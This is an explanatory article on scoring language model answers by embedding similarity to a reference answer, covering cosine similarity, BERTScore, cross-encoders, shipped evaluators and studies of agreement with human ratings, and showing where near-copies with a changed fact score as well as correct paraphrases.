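# Evaluating open-ended language model answers by embedding similarity to a reference answer, and where it fails

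## How an answer is scored against a reference

Embedding similarity is a way to grade a language model's answer automatically when a good answer could be worded in many ways. The evaluator first chooses a reference answer, written by a person or a strong model and treated as good. A neural network then converts the reference answer and the answer being graded (the candidate answer) into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the score measures how similar the lists are. The method takes little compute and needs no human grader once the references exist, but a wrong answer can score well if it resembles the reference.

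*SemScore* (2024), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example of such a question: "My dog has eaten some chocolate. What should I do?" The model Vicuna-13B replies with several paragraphs on how much the dog ate and of what kind, the symptoms to expect, and the need to call a vet. GPT-4 replies with four numbered steps. The two replies give much the same advice in different sentences, so a grader who required the wording of one would have to fail the other.

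### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic graders compare strings. Exact match gives 1 if the candidate is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. Word-level F1 is more lenient. It combines precision (P), the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate, as 2PR/(P + R). BLEU, from machine translation, calculates the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, for each length from one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference occurs in the candidate.

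All of these can reject good answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a reading-comprehension benchmark. Asked how far sea levels will rise, a system answered "0.5–1.4 m" and scored an F1 of 0 against the reference "50–140 cm". Another answer was wrong but scored 0.84. The question was about the believed relationship between two classes of computational problems, and the system answered "P is not equal to NP" where the reference had "NP is not equal to co-NP". In the same paper, human raters compared references with answers that had failed exact match and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. The problem is worse for the longer answers of modern language models. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that exact match and word overlap underestimate accuracy by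 over 50%.

BLEU can also score a wrong answer above a right one. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares "people like" with the reference and the second shares only "cars". Embeddings seemed likely to fix this, since a network trained on a large amount of text could give "imported" and "foreign" similar vectors.

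### From text to a number

An embedding is the list of numbers that a network, the embedding model, assigns to a text. The model in the *SemScore* tutorial produces 768 numbers per text, and Alibaba's models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produce between 1,024 and 4,096. A person can't interpret any single number, but the embedding model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar content.

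The usual training is contrastive. The network receives pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a relevant document, along with texts that do not belong, the negatives. With s⁺ for the similarity of the true pair, s⁻ for the similarity to a negative and τ for a constant that sets how sharply differences count, the loss for one pair is, in its basic form:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

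The loss falls when the two texts in a true pair move closer together or a negative moves farther away. Most negatives don't have to be collected separately, because in a batch of B pairs the other B − 1 documents serve as negatives for each query (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026). Developers also add "hard" negatives, which are texts that look relevant but aren't.

An embedding model learns what counts as "similar" from its training pairs. Most negatives in a batch are documents about other subjects, which are easy to tell apart from the correct match. Negatives that are on the right subject but get one fact wrong are rare unless someone adds them deliberately. The matching pairs can also be only loosely related. One training set used in *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) treats two sentences as a match if they come from the same section of a Wikipedia article.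 It matches "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988" with a sentence about Arnold gaining media attention in 2012, though neither sentence could substitute for the other.

Filtering can have the same effect. The Qwen3 team generated about 150 million pairs and kept about 12 million for a second stage of training, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7. The filter would exclude a true match in very different words if the pair scored below 0.7.

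Cosine similarity, the standard comparison, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the two lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction, so the result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. In the *SemScore* tutorial, "lemon" and "orange" score 0.534, while "lemon" and "car" score 0.291. "Car" and "money" score 0.341, so words with little in common can score well above zero.

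The following complete example uses invented sentences and numbers, and its embeddings have three entries instead of the hundreds or thousands in a real embedding.

| Text | Embedding | Length | Dot product with reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "Chocolate is toxic to dogs." | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Correct paraphrase: "Cocoa poisons canines." | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.889 |
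| Wrong near-copy: "Chocolate is not toxic to dogs." | (2, 0, 2) | 2.83 | 8 | 0.943 |

The wrong answer gets the higher score. It differs from the reference in one entry, while the paraphrase differs in two. The middle entry may be what separates toxic from harmless, but the formula cannot give it more weight than the others. Using straight-line distance instead of the angle would not help, because the wrong answer is 1 away from the reference and the paraphrase is 1.41 away. Real embedding models may or may not arrange texts like this, and much of the evidence on the method concerns how often they do.

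### Three designs and their costs

The network embeds the reference and the candidate separately, and the cosine is the only comparison between them. For each text, the network produces a vector for every word piece (a word or a fragment of one), and these must be reduced to a single vector. Reimers and Gurevych average them by default, while the Qwen3 models take the vector at a marker appended to the end of the text. Both methods represent a whole answer, with all its claims and numbers, as one vector of fixed length.

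Embedding similarity is attractive because it is fast to compute. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, a network that reads two sentences together has to run 49,995,000 times, which takes about 65 hours on the graphics card Reimers and Gurevych used. Embedding all 10,000 sentences takes about 5 seconds, and computing the cosine similarities takes a hundredth of a second.

That comparison is about search, whereas grading compares each candidate only with its own reference. 10,000 answers therefore need 10,000 joint readings, which take under a minute at the rate behind the 65-hour figure. Embeddings save less time here than in search. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* that an evaluator can store the reference embeddings and reuse them for every new model, which almost halves the running time.

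**BERTScore.** This design keeps the word pieces separate. The network gives each piece a vector that depends on its surroundings, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". Call the vectors of the reference x₁ … xₖ and those of the candidate y₁ … yₗ. Each piece is then paired with the most similar piece on the other side:

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

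F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall R measures how well the candidate covers the reference, and precision P measures how well the reference covers the candidate. R falls when the candidate omits something in the reference, and P falls when it adds something the reference lacks. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

Raw scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so Zhang, Kishore and colleagues rescale them. For each language and model, they take the average score of a million random sentence pairs from a web crawl as a baseline b. The rescaled recall is (R − b)/(1 − b), and they rescale precision and F1 the same way. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.93 would become 0.53. They say the rescaling is for readability. It doesn't change the order of the scores, so an answer that outscored a better one before rescaling still does.

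Because the score averages over word pieces, a small change of fact may barely lower it. Suppose a reference has 12 word pieces, and the candidate repeats them all and inserts "not". In this invented example, each repeated piece matches its counterpart with a similarity of 1.0, and the best match for "not" is 0.5. Then R is 1, P is 12.5/13 or 0.962, and F1 is 0.98. In practice "not" also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, so the true loss may be larger. But "not" is still only one term in the average, and it counts for less as the answer gets longer.

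BERTScore runs the network once per text, as the single-embedding method does, and then computes the similarity between every token in the answer and every token in the reference. An answer of 200 tokens and a reference of 150 give 30,000 similarities, which are quick to compute. Storing the references takes more space than with single embeddings, because each reference needs a vector for every token.

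A cross-encoder reads the two texts together, with a separator between them, and outputs a single score. It can compare "toxic" with "not toxic" directly, instead of comparing a separate embedding of each text. Reimers and Gurevych tested both approaches on arguments from social media, which counted as similar only if both the claim and the reasoning matched. On topics absent from training, the version of their network that embedded each text separately scored about 7 points lower in rank correlation than the version that read both together.

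SAS, the answer grader built by Risch and colleagues, reads the reference and the candidate together. In one example, the question is how many plant species the Amazon region has, the reference is "40,000" and the candidate is "tens of thousands". Exact match and F1 give 0, SAS gives 0.55, and human judgment was 0.50. Because SAS reads the texts together, it can't process either one in advance and store the result, so each new candidate requires a new run over both texts. The English network in SAS learned from human ratings of how similar two sentences are, so even with joint reading, its score estimates similarity rather than correctness. The rerankers in the Qwen3 family, which are cross-encoders for sorting search results, also take an instruction, and they compute the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

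### What a valid score would have to do

For a score s and a reference r, the condition is simple to write down. For every correct answer c and every wrong answer w to the same question,

s(r, c) > s(r, w).

Every correct answer has to lie closer to the reference than any wrong one. The invented example about chocolate breaks this condition with a single pair. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tests the same inequality by comparing a faithful rewrite with a near-copy that has one corrupted fact. Reimers and Gurevych's triplet training applies a similar condition, penalising the network unless the match lies closer to a given sentence than the non-match does, by a set margin. The mathematics therefore doesn't rule out a network that satisfies the condition. Whether a network does so depends on which triplets it has seen and whether its training generalises to new ones.

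Three features of the usual set-up make the condition hard to meet.

The similarity score is computed from the answer and the reference, without the question. When asked which teachers are retiring the most, a system answered "secondary school", while the reference was "secondary school teachers". Bulian and colleagues count the two as equivalent, but only because the question already contains the word "teachers". With a different question, the same two strings could be different answers, but their cosine similarity would be the same.

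The comparison is also symmetric. Swapping the reference and the candidate leaves the cosine and the BERTScore F1 unchanged, although BERTScore precision and recall switch values. Correctness is not symmetric, because it depends on which text is the reference. If the reference for Southern California's weather is "infrequent rain", the candidate "rain" omits the important part. But a candidate can differ from the reference by adding something true and useful. Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". Bulian and colleagues therefore define a good substitute asymmetrically, as an answer that contains at least the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive.

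A single reference also has to represent every correct answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) gives the question of who hosted the British quiz show *They Think It's All Over*, for which the benchmark accepts both Lee Mack and Nick Hancock. If the benchmark had listed only one, no measure of meaning would have marked the other correct, because the names refer to different people. Extra references help, and evaluators usually take the highest score across all of them. But they cost money to collect, and an open question like the one about the dog has an unlimited number of good answers.

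### What people use the score for

Reference-based scoring assumes that the closer an output is to the reference, the better it is (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*). Developers rely on this assumption in four ways, which do not all require the same thing from the score.

Ranking models is the use that requires the least accuracy from individual scores. The evaluator averages each model's scores over many questions, as the *SemScore* tutorial does with GPT-4's answers as references, so errors on single answers can cancel out, provided they do not favour one model's style.

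Accepting or rejecting individual answers is the most demanding use of similarity scores. It needs a cut-off, the similarity value above which an answer passes, and the same cut-off usually has to serve every question. A single cut-off can fail even when the right answer to each question scores higher than the wrong one. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.95 and 0.90, and those to another score 0.85 and 0.80. Any cut-off low enough to accept the right answer at 0.85 also accepts the wrong answer at 0.90.

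When a model writes several answers to a question, a system can score each one by its similarity to a reference and keep the nearest. Only the ranking of answers within that question matters for this use. If the wrong answer ranks first, the system returns it, even if the rest of the ranking is correct.

The fourth use is as a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rewards a model for explanations whose embeddings are close to that of a reference explanation. It uses GRPO, a training method that samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. The embeddings of explanations in the dataset are all fairly close together, so the reward subtracts a baseline from the cosine similarity and multiplies the result by four to spread the values out. A final answer that matches exactly earns a separate reward of 1.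 Unlike the other uses, training changes the answers in whatever direction raises the score, so a flaw that is rare in ordinary answers may become common.

### A shipped evaluator

LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models, includes an evaluator that passes or fails individual answers. It embeds the response and the reference, computes their similarity, and passes the response if the similarity reaches a threshold, set to 0.8 by default (LlamaIndex documentation, *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*). According to a comment in the code, supplying the question has no effect.

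The documentation gives three examples. In two, the reference is a paragraph on why the colour of the sky varies and why it looks blue on a clear day. The answer "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.875 and passes. An apology for not having enough context to answer scores 0.722, which is high for a reply with no information about the sky, but it fails, as it should. In the third example, the reference is "The sky is blue", and the answer "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 and passes.

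That last run used a different embedding model and a cut-off of 0.6, so its score of 0.918 is not directly comparable with the correct answer's 0.875. It would also have passed at a cut-off of 0.8. LlamaIndex adds that a high score does not imply a correct answer, and that the similarity mainly captures relevancy, since both sentences are about the sky and colours. This is a fair description of the tool, but the output field named "Passing" could suggest that the answer is correct.

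Other products work similarly. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, uses cosine similarity by default and passes an output that is close enough to any one of several references. The examples in its *Similarity (embeddings)* documentation use a threshold of 0.8. OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes a cosine option with a user-set pass threshold, available for evaluation but not for training. OpenAI has since scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, and its *Deprecations* page points users to Promptfoo. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same routine, embedding two texts and comparing their cosine with a constant, in filters that discard redundant documents and in caches that reuse old answers.

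A cut-off can produce two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass. A false rejection is a right answer that fails, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that fail. Raising the cut-off reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In the invented chocolate example, no cut-off classifies both answers correctly, because the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. A cut-off of 0.80 accepts both, 0.95 rejects both, and 0.90 accepts only the wrong one.

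Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a cut-off. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) expresses it as the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.92 and 0.85 and two wrong ones score 0.88 and 0.70, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to outrank right ones. The chocolate example has an AUROC of 0 because the wrong answer scores higher in its only pairing.

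A score can have a perfect AUROC and still accept wrong answers at a fixed cut-off. The *embedding distance* documentation for LangChain, another application library, defines distance as one minus the cosine similarity. In its example, "I shall go" is 0.038 from "I will go" and 0.097 from "I shan't go". The paraphrase is closer than the negation, so the AUROC for this one pairing is 1. But the similarities are 0.962 and 0.903, so a cut-off of 0.8 accepts both.

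## How far the scores agree with human ratings

Researchers usually test an automatic score by having people rate the same answers and measuring how well the scores and ratings agree. Embedding similarity often agrees well with human ratings when both are averaged over each model's answers. For individual answers, agreement ranges from weak to fairly strong, and is sometimes no better than for word overlap.

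### Putting twelve models in order

*SemScore*, the paper by Aynetdinov and Akbik behind the chocolate tutorial, reports some of the strongest evidence for the method. It used 252 instructions, from blog post suggestions to coding and logic problems, each with a reference answer written by a human expert. Twelve models answered them. The weakest were plain GPT-3 and LLaMA, which were not trained to follow instructions, and the strongest was GPT-4. People graded every answer from A to D, and Aynetdinov and Akbik ranked the models by average grade. They then embedded each answer and its reference with all-mpnet-base-v2, a fairly small network trained on a billion sentence pairs, and averaged the cosine similarities for each model.

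They compared the two sets of averages with two statistics. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line if one plots the scores x against the ratings y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Kendall's τ uses only the order. For every pair of models, the score and the raters either agree on which is better (a concordant pair, counted in C) or disagree (a discordant pair, counted in D). With n models and no ties,

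τ = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A third statistic, Spearman's ρ, is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of raw values. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), a study of automatic graders for descriptions of software, gives priority to the two rank statistics because the steps on the experts' 1-to-5 grading scale may not be equal in size.

Twelve models form 66 pairs. The embedding score ordered four of them differently from the raters, so Kendall's τ is (62 − 4)/66, or 0.879. BERTScore ordered five differently (0.848) and ROUGE-L seven (0.788). The embedding score therefore matched the raters on only three more pairs than ROUGE-L, which counts shared words. Pearson's r was 0.970 for the embedding score, 0.944 for BERTScore and 0.933 for ROUGE-L.

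Aynetdinov and Akbik also prompted GPT-4 to judge the answers. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.855 across eleven models, with GPT-4's own answers left out to avoid self-grading. They conclude that the embedding score did better than the language-model judges, but the ranks make this less convincing, because the GPT-4 judge misplaced only one model relative to the others. It ranked Alpaca last, while people ranked it seventh of the twelve, and it ordered the other ten exactly as people did.

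The human ratings are also limited evidence. Ratings for eight of the models came from an earlier study. For the other four, one person did most of the grading and a second checked a sample. Their agreement was decent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But the differences between the leading scores depend on a few close pairs, and another rater might have reversed some of those.

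The choice of network also mattered. Aynetdinov and Akbik got a τ of 0.870 when they averaged the vectors from the network they had used for BERTScore into one embedding per text. Using only the vector of a marker at the start of the text lowered τ to 0.756, below ROUGE-L's. They recommend naming the embedding model when reporting the score.

### What the averages hide

The ranks look quite different among only the best models on the list. That comparison is more useful, because people choosing between models today rarely compare plain GPT-3 with GPT-4.

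| Model | Human rank | Embedding score | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| text-davinci-002 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

These four models form six pairs. The embedding score misorders two of them, BERTScore three and ROUGE-L four, which gives τ values of 0.33, 0 and −0.33. Six pairs are too few to establish how well any of the scores separates good models, but the high overall figures clearly don't come from this part of the ranking. Of all 66 pairs, 35 contain one of the five best models and one of the seven worst, and all three scores order those 35 correctly.

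Averaging a model's scores over many answers also removes most of their random error. As an invented example, suppose the score equals the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Ratings vary around each model's own average with a standard deviation of 1, and the models' averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score and the rating then correlate at √(1.25/10.25), or 0.35, over single answers. Averaging over 252 answers reduces the error's standard deviation to 3/√252, or 0.19, and raises the correlation between model averages to 0.94, although the correlation over single answers is still 0.35.

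If the models are closer in quality, so that the standard deviation of their averages is only 0.1, the correlation between averages falls to 0.53, while the correlation over single answers barely changes, at 0.32. A figure like 0.97 therefore depends on how much the models differ and how many answers each one gave, as well as on the score.

The *SemScore* paper lists the scores of five short answers, and they show how loosely a single score can follow a rating:

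| Task | How the answer compares with the reference | Human grade | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the genres of the series *Manifest* | The same three genres plus "Thriller" | B | 0.913 |
| Write a post seeking collaborators | Different wording, same appeal | A | 0.722 |
| Find a Python loop | A loop over numbers, where the reference prints a list of fruit | A | 0.490 |
| Find words that fit a letter pattern | Three words, of which one is in the reference | C | 0.423 |
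| Name a word's part of speech | Repeats the sentence instead of answering "verb" | D | 0.163 |

The B answer scores higher than both A answers, and one of the A answers scores much closer to the C answer than to the other A answer. A cut-off of 0.8, the default in LlamaIndex's evaluator, would pass only the answer with the extra genre. Aynetdinov and Akbik chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't give an error rate, but they show that the score can rank models well and still be a poor basis for passing or failing individual answers.

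Earlier research on other automatic scores found the same pattern. Oliva and colleagues review studies from 2017 and 2020 in which scores matched human ratings more closely for whole systems than for single sentences. Agreement was weaker among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. In the 2017 study, the scores were good for identifying poor systems but less reliable for distinguishing medium outputs from good ones.

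*RECOM* (2026) ran a similar test of current practice, using open-ended questions from Reddit. Cosine similarity separated real answers from random ones with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) above 2, which is very large. Between models, d was below 0.1. Length explained little of the gap between real and random answers, so the embeddings were capturing content. They could separate answers that belonged to the question from those that didn't, which is much easier than identifying the better of two relevant answers.

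Averaging scores by model doesn't guarantee high agreement with human ratings. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), human graders marked 1,800 short medical answers as correct or incorrect. Across models, BERTScore's correlation with the human grades was 0.80 (Pearson) and 0.72 (Spearman). A language-model judge reached 0.98 on both.

### Short answers, one pair at a time

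Risch and colleagues compared their cross-encoder, SAS, with other scores without averaging over models. They had people label pairs of answers as different, roughly similar or equivalent. Then they split the pairs by whether the two answers shared any words, because scores based on word overlap are bound to fail when they don't.

Two of their datasets matter most here. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, they compared 942 pairs of reference answers that different people had given to the same question. For NQ-open, which consists of questions typed into Google, they used 3,658 pairs of a reference and a model's answer, with existing labels for whether the answer was correct. These are the Pearson correlations with the human labels:

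| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of single embeddings | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore, network trained on similarity | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAS (cross-encoder) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
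| One annotator against another | 0.61 | 0.68 | – | – |

On SQuAD, the embedding scores agree with human ratings fairly close to as well as two people agree with each other. They also capture much of the similarity that word overlap misses when the answers share no words. Training the network on similarity ratings helped a lot. On the pairs without shared words, BERTScore reached only 0.27 with an ordinary language network, compared with 0.52 for the version in the table.

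NQ-open is closer to real grading, and the results there are much weaker. In the 85% of pairs where the model's answer shares no words with the reference, the cosine reaches only 0.23. In the rest it reaches 0.38, about the same as F1 (0.37) and ROUGE-L (0.40). The labels may explain part of the drop, because SQuAD's annotators judged whether two answers were similar, which the networks were trained to estimate, while NQ-open's labels record whether an answer was right.

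Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, rechecked the same data and removed duplicates and vague questions. They preferred rank correlations because labels with only three values don't suit Pearson's r. By Kendall's τ, SAS lost its lead on the NQ-open pairs without shared words. It scored 0.16, the same as ROUGE-L, compared with 0.17 for the cosine and 0.18 for the trained BERTScore. All four correlations are low, and Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus point out that people arguably need a semantic score most when a correct answer uses entirely different words.

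They also looked at answers that people had marked definitely correct but SAS had scored near zero. Names, including place names and aliases, were the largest group. Their examples of difficult pairs include "Randall Flagg" and "Walter Padick", two names for one character in *The Dark Tower*, and "OWN" and "Oprah Winfrey Network". Nothing in the words connects the first pair, so matching them requires knowledge of the story.

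Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tried to fix this by training an embedding model on almost 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures. Spearman's ρ rose only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.25, on the pairs without shared words. The approach is also limited because no list of names can be complete.

Numbers were also a problem for SAS. It gave the pair "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09, but 0.89 when the order was reversed. Cosine similarity can't have this fault because it is symmetric. Training on numbers written as digits and as words brought no meaningful improvement.

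### Preferences between chatbot answers

Answers to chatbot prompts are longer, and often none of them is strictly right or wrong. Chang, Kim and colleagues (*BLEUBERI*, 2025) studied such answers using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and choose the better one. They drew 900 of these pairs, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. The site has no reference answers, so they had several language models write them and kept the 889 prompts that every model was willing to answer. A score agrees with the voter if it is higher for the preferred answer, so guessing would agree half the time.

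Always picking the longer answer agreed with human ratings in 65.1% of cases. BLEU with five references agreed in 74.2%. BERTScore and ROUGE-L, each with a single reference written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed about as often as BLEU did, so BERTScore's contextual vectors had no clear advantage over counting shared word sequences.

For comparison, Chang and colleagues ran two reward models, networks trained on human preferences to score an answer without a reference. They report 76.7% for the smaller model and 77.6% for the larger in the results section, but 75.6% for the larger in the introduction. The latest version, prepared for the NeurIPS conference in October 2025, still has both figures for the larger model. BLEU comes close to either figure, and with 889 pairs each percentage has a margin of error of about three points.

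These percentages translate into the earlier statistics. An agreement rate p corresponds to (C − D)/(C + D) = 2p − 1, so 74.2% is 0.48 on Kendall's scale and the length rule is 0.30. More than half of BLEU's agreement above chance is thus within reach of a rule that never looks at the content. (BLEU is not simply measuring length, however. Chang and colleagues found that neither its word-sequence part nor its penalty for short answers did well alone.)

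In one example, the prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, and the reference answer gives 6.1 billion. BLEU correctly scores an answer with 6.1 billion and headings for both languages higher than one with 5.1 billion. The correct figure matches the reference word for word, so the answer closer to the reference is also the correct one. Closeness and correctness diverged most often in mathematics and reasoning, where BLEU agreed poorly with human ratings, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

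Chang and colleagues also used BLEU as a reward in GRPO. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 45.9 after training with the smaller reward model. In smaller runs with five references per prompt, models trained with BERTScore and BLEU rewards both averaged 44.2.

### How much depends on the references

In the same study, BLEU's agreement with voters depended on which model wrote the reference. Agreement was over 72% with one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but fell to 60.9% with references by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which is lower than the agreement from simply picking the longer answer.

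A strong model doesn't necessarily write good references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 69.5% agreement with human ratings, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their length. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length between references and answers was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Most word sequences in a very long reference match neither answer, and the few matches carry little weight. BERTScore's recall could suffer similarly, since neither answer covers much of a very long reference.

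BLEU's agreement with human ratings improved as references were added, up to five. But the sets also differed in who wrote them. Gemini and DeepSeek wrote the set of two, and Claude's reference was included only from four onward, so some of the improvement may come from better references instead of more of them. A single reference by Claude already gave over 72% agreement, and going from that reference to five added about two points at most, which is within the margin of error. An evaluator with a limited budget is probably better off with one good reference of the right length than several mediocre ones.

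Human references can also be wrong. When NQ-open asked what you call a person who cannot speak, a model answered "mute", but the reference was "sign language". After Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus corrected the labels of 70 pairs that SAS and people had scored very differently, SAS's correlation with human ratings rose by about a point. One study reviewed by Oliva and colleagues replaced the reference summaries of news articles with new ones by freelance writers, and ROUGE-L then agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness.

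Another problem, which better scoring can't solve, is that an answer can be better than the reference. Every improvement then moves it further from the text that defines a perfect score. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people preferred GPT-3's news summaries, while reference-based scores ranked the systems in the opposite order. Answers will surpass their references more often as models improve, at least where the references are old or come from weaker writers.

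### Expert ratings of longer answers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared embedding scores with ratings by people with relevant knowledge, on texts longer than a name or a date. Their results vary widely.

The least favourable result comes from German law. In *BenGER* (2026), graders marked 45 solutions to legal cases without knowing who had written them. Sentence-embedding similarity correlated with their marks at 0.32. Word-overlap scores correlated much more strongly, with BLEU at 0.70, ROUGE at 0.68 and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and word stems, at 0.72. These values are uncertain because there were only 45 solutions. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56 for embedding similarity and from about 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU. The length of the solutions accounts for part of the word-overlap result. A plausible reason for the rest is that a legal solution has to name particular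 provisions and apply particular terms. All 45 texts discuss the same kind of material and so may have similar embeddings, while the terms a solution shares with the reference show which steps it includes. The graders also used a rubric based on the reference solution, which favours any score that compares an answer with that solution.

*SEFORA* (2026) collected instructors' comments on student essays and had annotators score how similar pairs of comments were. Word overlap had a Pearson correlation with those scores below 0.1, and BERTScore and two widely used small embedding models stayed below 0.3. One of these embedding models belongs to the MPNet family, like the network that reached 0.97 over the twelve model averages. A larger model from OpenAI reached 0.67, but only after the researchers put a phrase before each comment identifying it as an instructor's feedback on a student's paragraph.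 They still considered its scores too far from human judgment to rely on. The embeddings fell short even though the annotators were judging similarity, which is what embeddings are supposed to measure.

Agreement with human ratings was higher in a study of insurance texts. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of 0.73 between human judgments and the cosine similarity of embeddings from BERT, an early neural language model. This score and a language-model judge were among the best automatic measures in the study. But cosine similarity between weighted word counts reached 0.68, so most of the agreement could be achieved without a neural network. This may be because insurance texts have a limited vocabulary, so correct answers tend to use the same words as the reference.

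For answers from assistants that help people analyse data in charts, *Lexara-RF* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore. The embedding-based BERTScore clearly does better here than the two word-overlap scores, but it still leaves about four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained (1 − 0.46² = 0.79).

Agreement with human ratings can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of score. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) applied BERTScore to three sets of questions. BERTScore agreed well with human ratings on WikiEval but poorly on ASQA and Antique, and ROUGE-L followed a similar pattern. Checking BERTScore only on WikiEval would therefore have overstated its reliability on the other two. In medicine, *MedHELM* (2025) had 20 clinicians rate answers from two open-ended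 benchmarks. It kept BERTScore and ROUGE only as secondary measures because of their limited alignment with clinical judgment.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In a 2009 comparison on weather forecasts that Oliva and colleagues review, most automatic scores agreed better with non-experts than with experts. If this holds more widely, validation with crowd workers will tend to overstate how well a score does on specialist questions.

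### What a correlation can and cannot establish

A high correlation over model averages is good evidence that the score can rank models that differ a lot, on similar questions with similar references. A high correlation over single answers is stronger evidence, because it means the score also follows the ratings within each model's output. Neither is enough to justify a cut-off, because adding 0.2 to every score would change which answers pass without changing any of the three correlation statistics. *RECOM* warns against a related mistake, reading a raw BERTScore of 85% as "85% similar", and recommends reporting the score of random pairs alongside it.

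The result also depends on what people rated. A Chatbot Arena vote records which answer a user liked, and users can like a longer or better formatted answer that contains a mistake they didn't notice. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts' overall preferences between long research answers agreed with automatic measures of recall and citation quality only 42–47% of the time. It concludes that such preferences are useful for judging whole systems but not for validating single measures or scores for single answers.

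Finally, a correlation gives little weight to errors that are rare in the sample. In another invented example, the score exactly equals the human rating for 980 of 1,000 answers, spread evenly over ratings from 1 to 5. The other 20 are near-copies of the reference with one fact changed, which people rate 1 but which score 5. Pearson's r for the whole set is still 0.92, despite the largest possible error on every near-copy. To test a score on such answers, researchers have to write them deliberately.

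## Tests that change the meaning and keep the words

Testers usually take a text that people already accept as good, introduce a known error, and check whether the score falls. Nobody has to rate the altered text, because the error makes it worse than the original. Testers also choose the kind and number of errors, so every item in a test can contain a mistake that appears in only one in a thousand ordinary answers.

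These tests vary in strictness. In the most lenient version, the score only has to drop when an error is added to the text. In a stricter version, a correct paraphrase has to score higher than the text with the error. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, adds a summary of the same document. Copies with typos or synonyms must score highest against the original, followed by the summary, then copies with a negation or a false fact. A document counts as a success only if the whole order is right.

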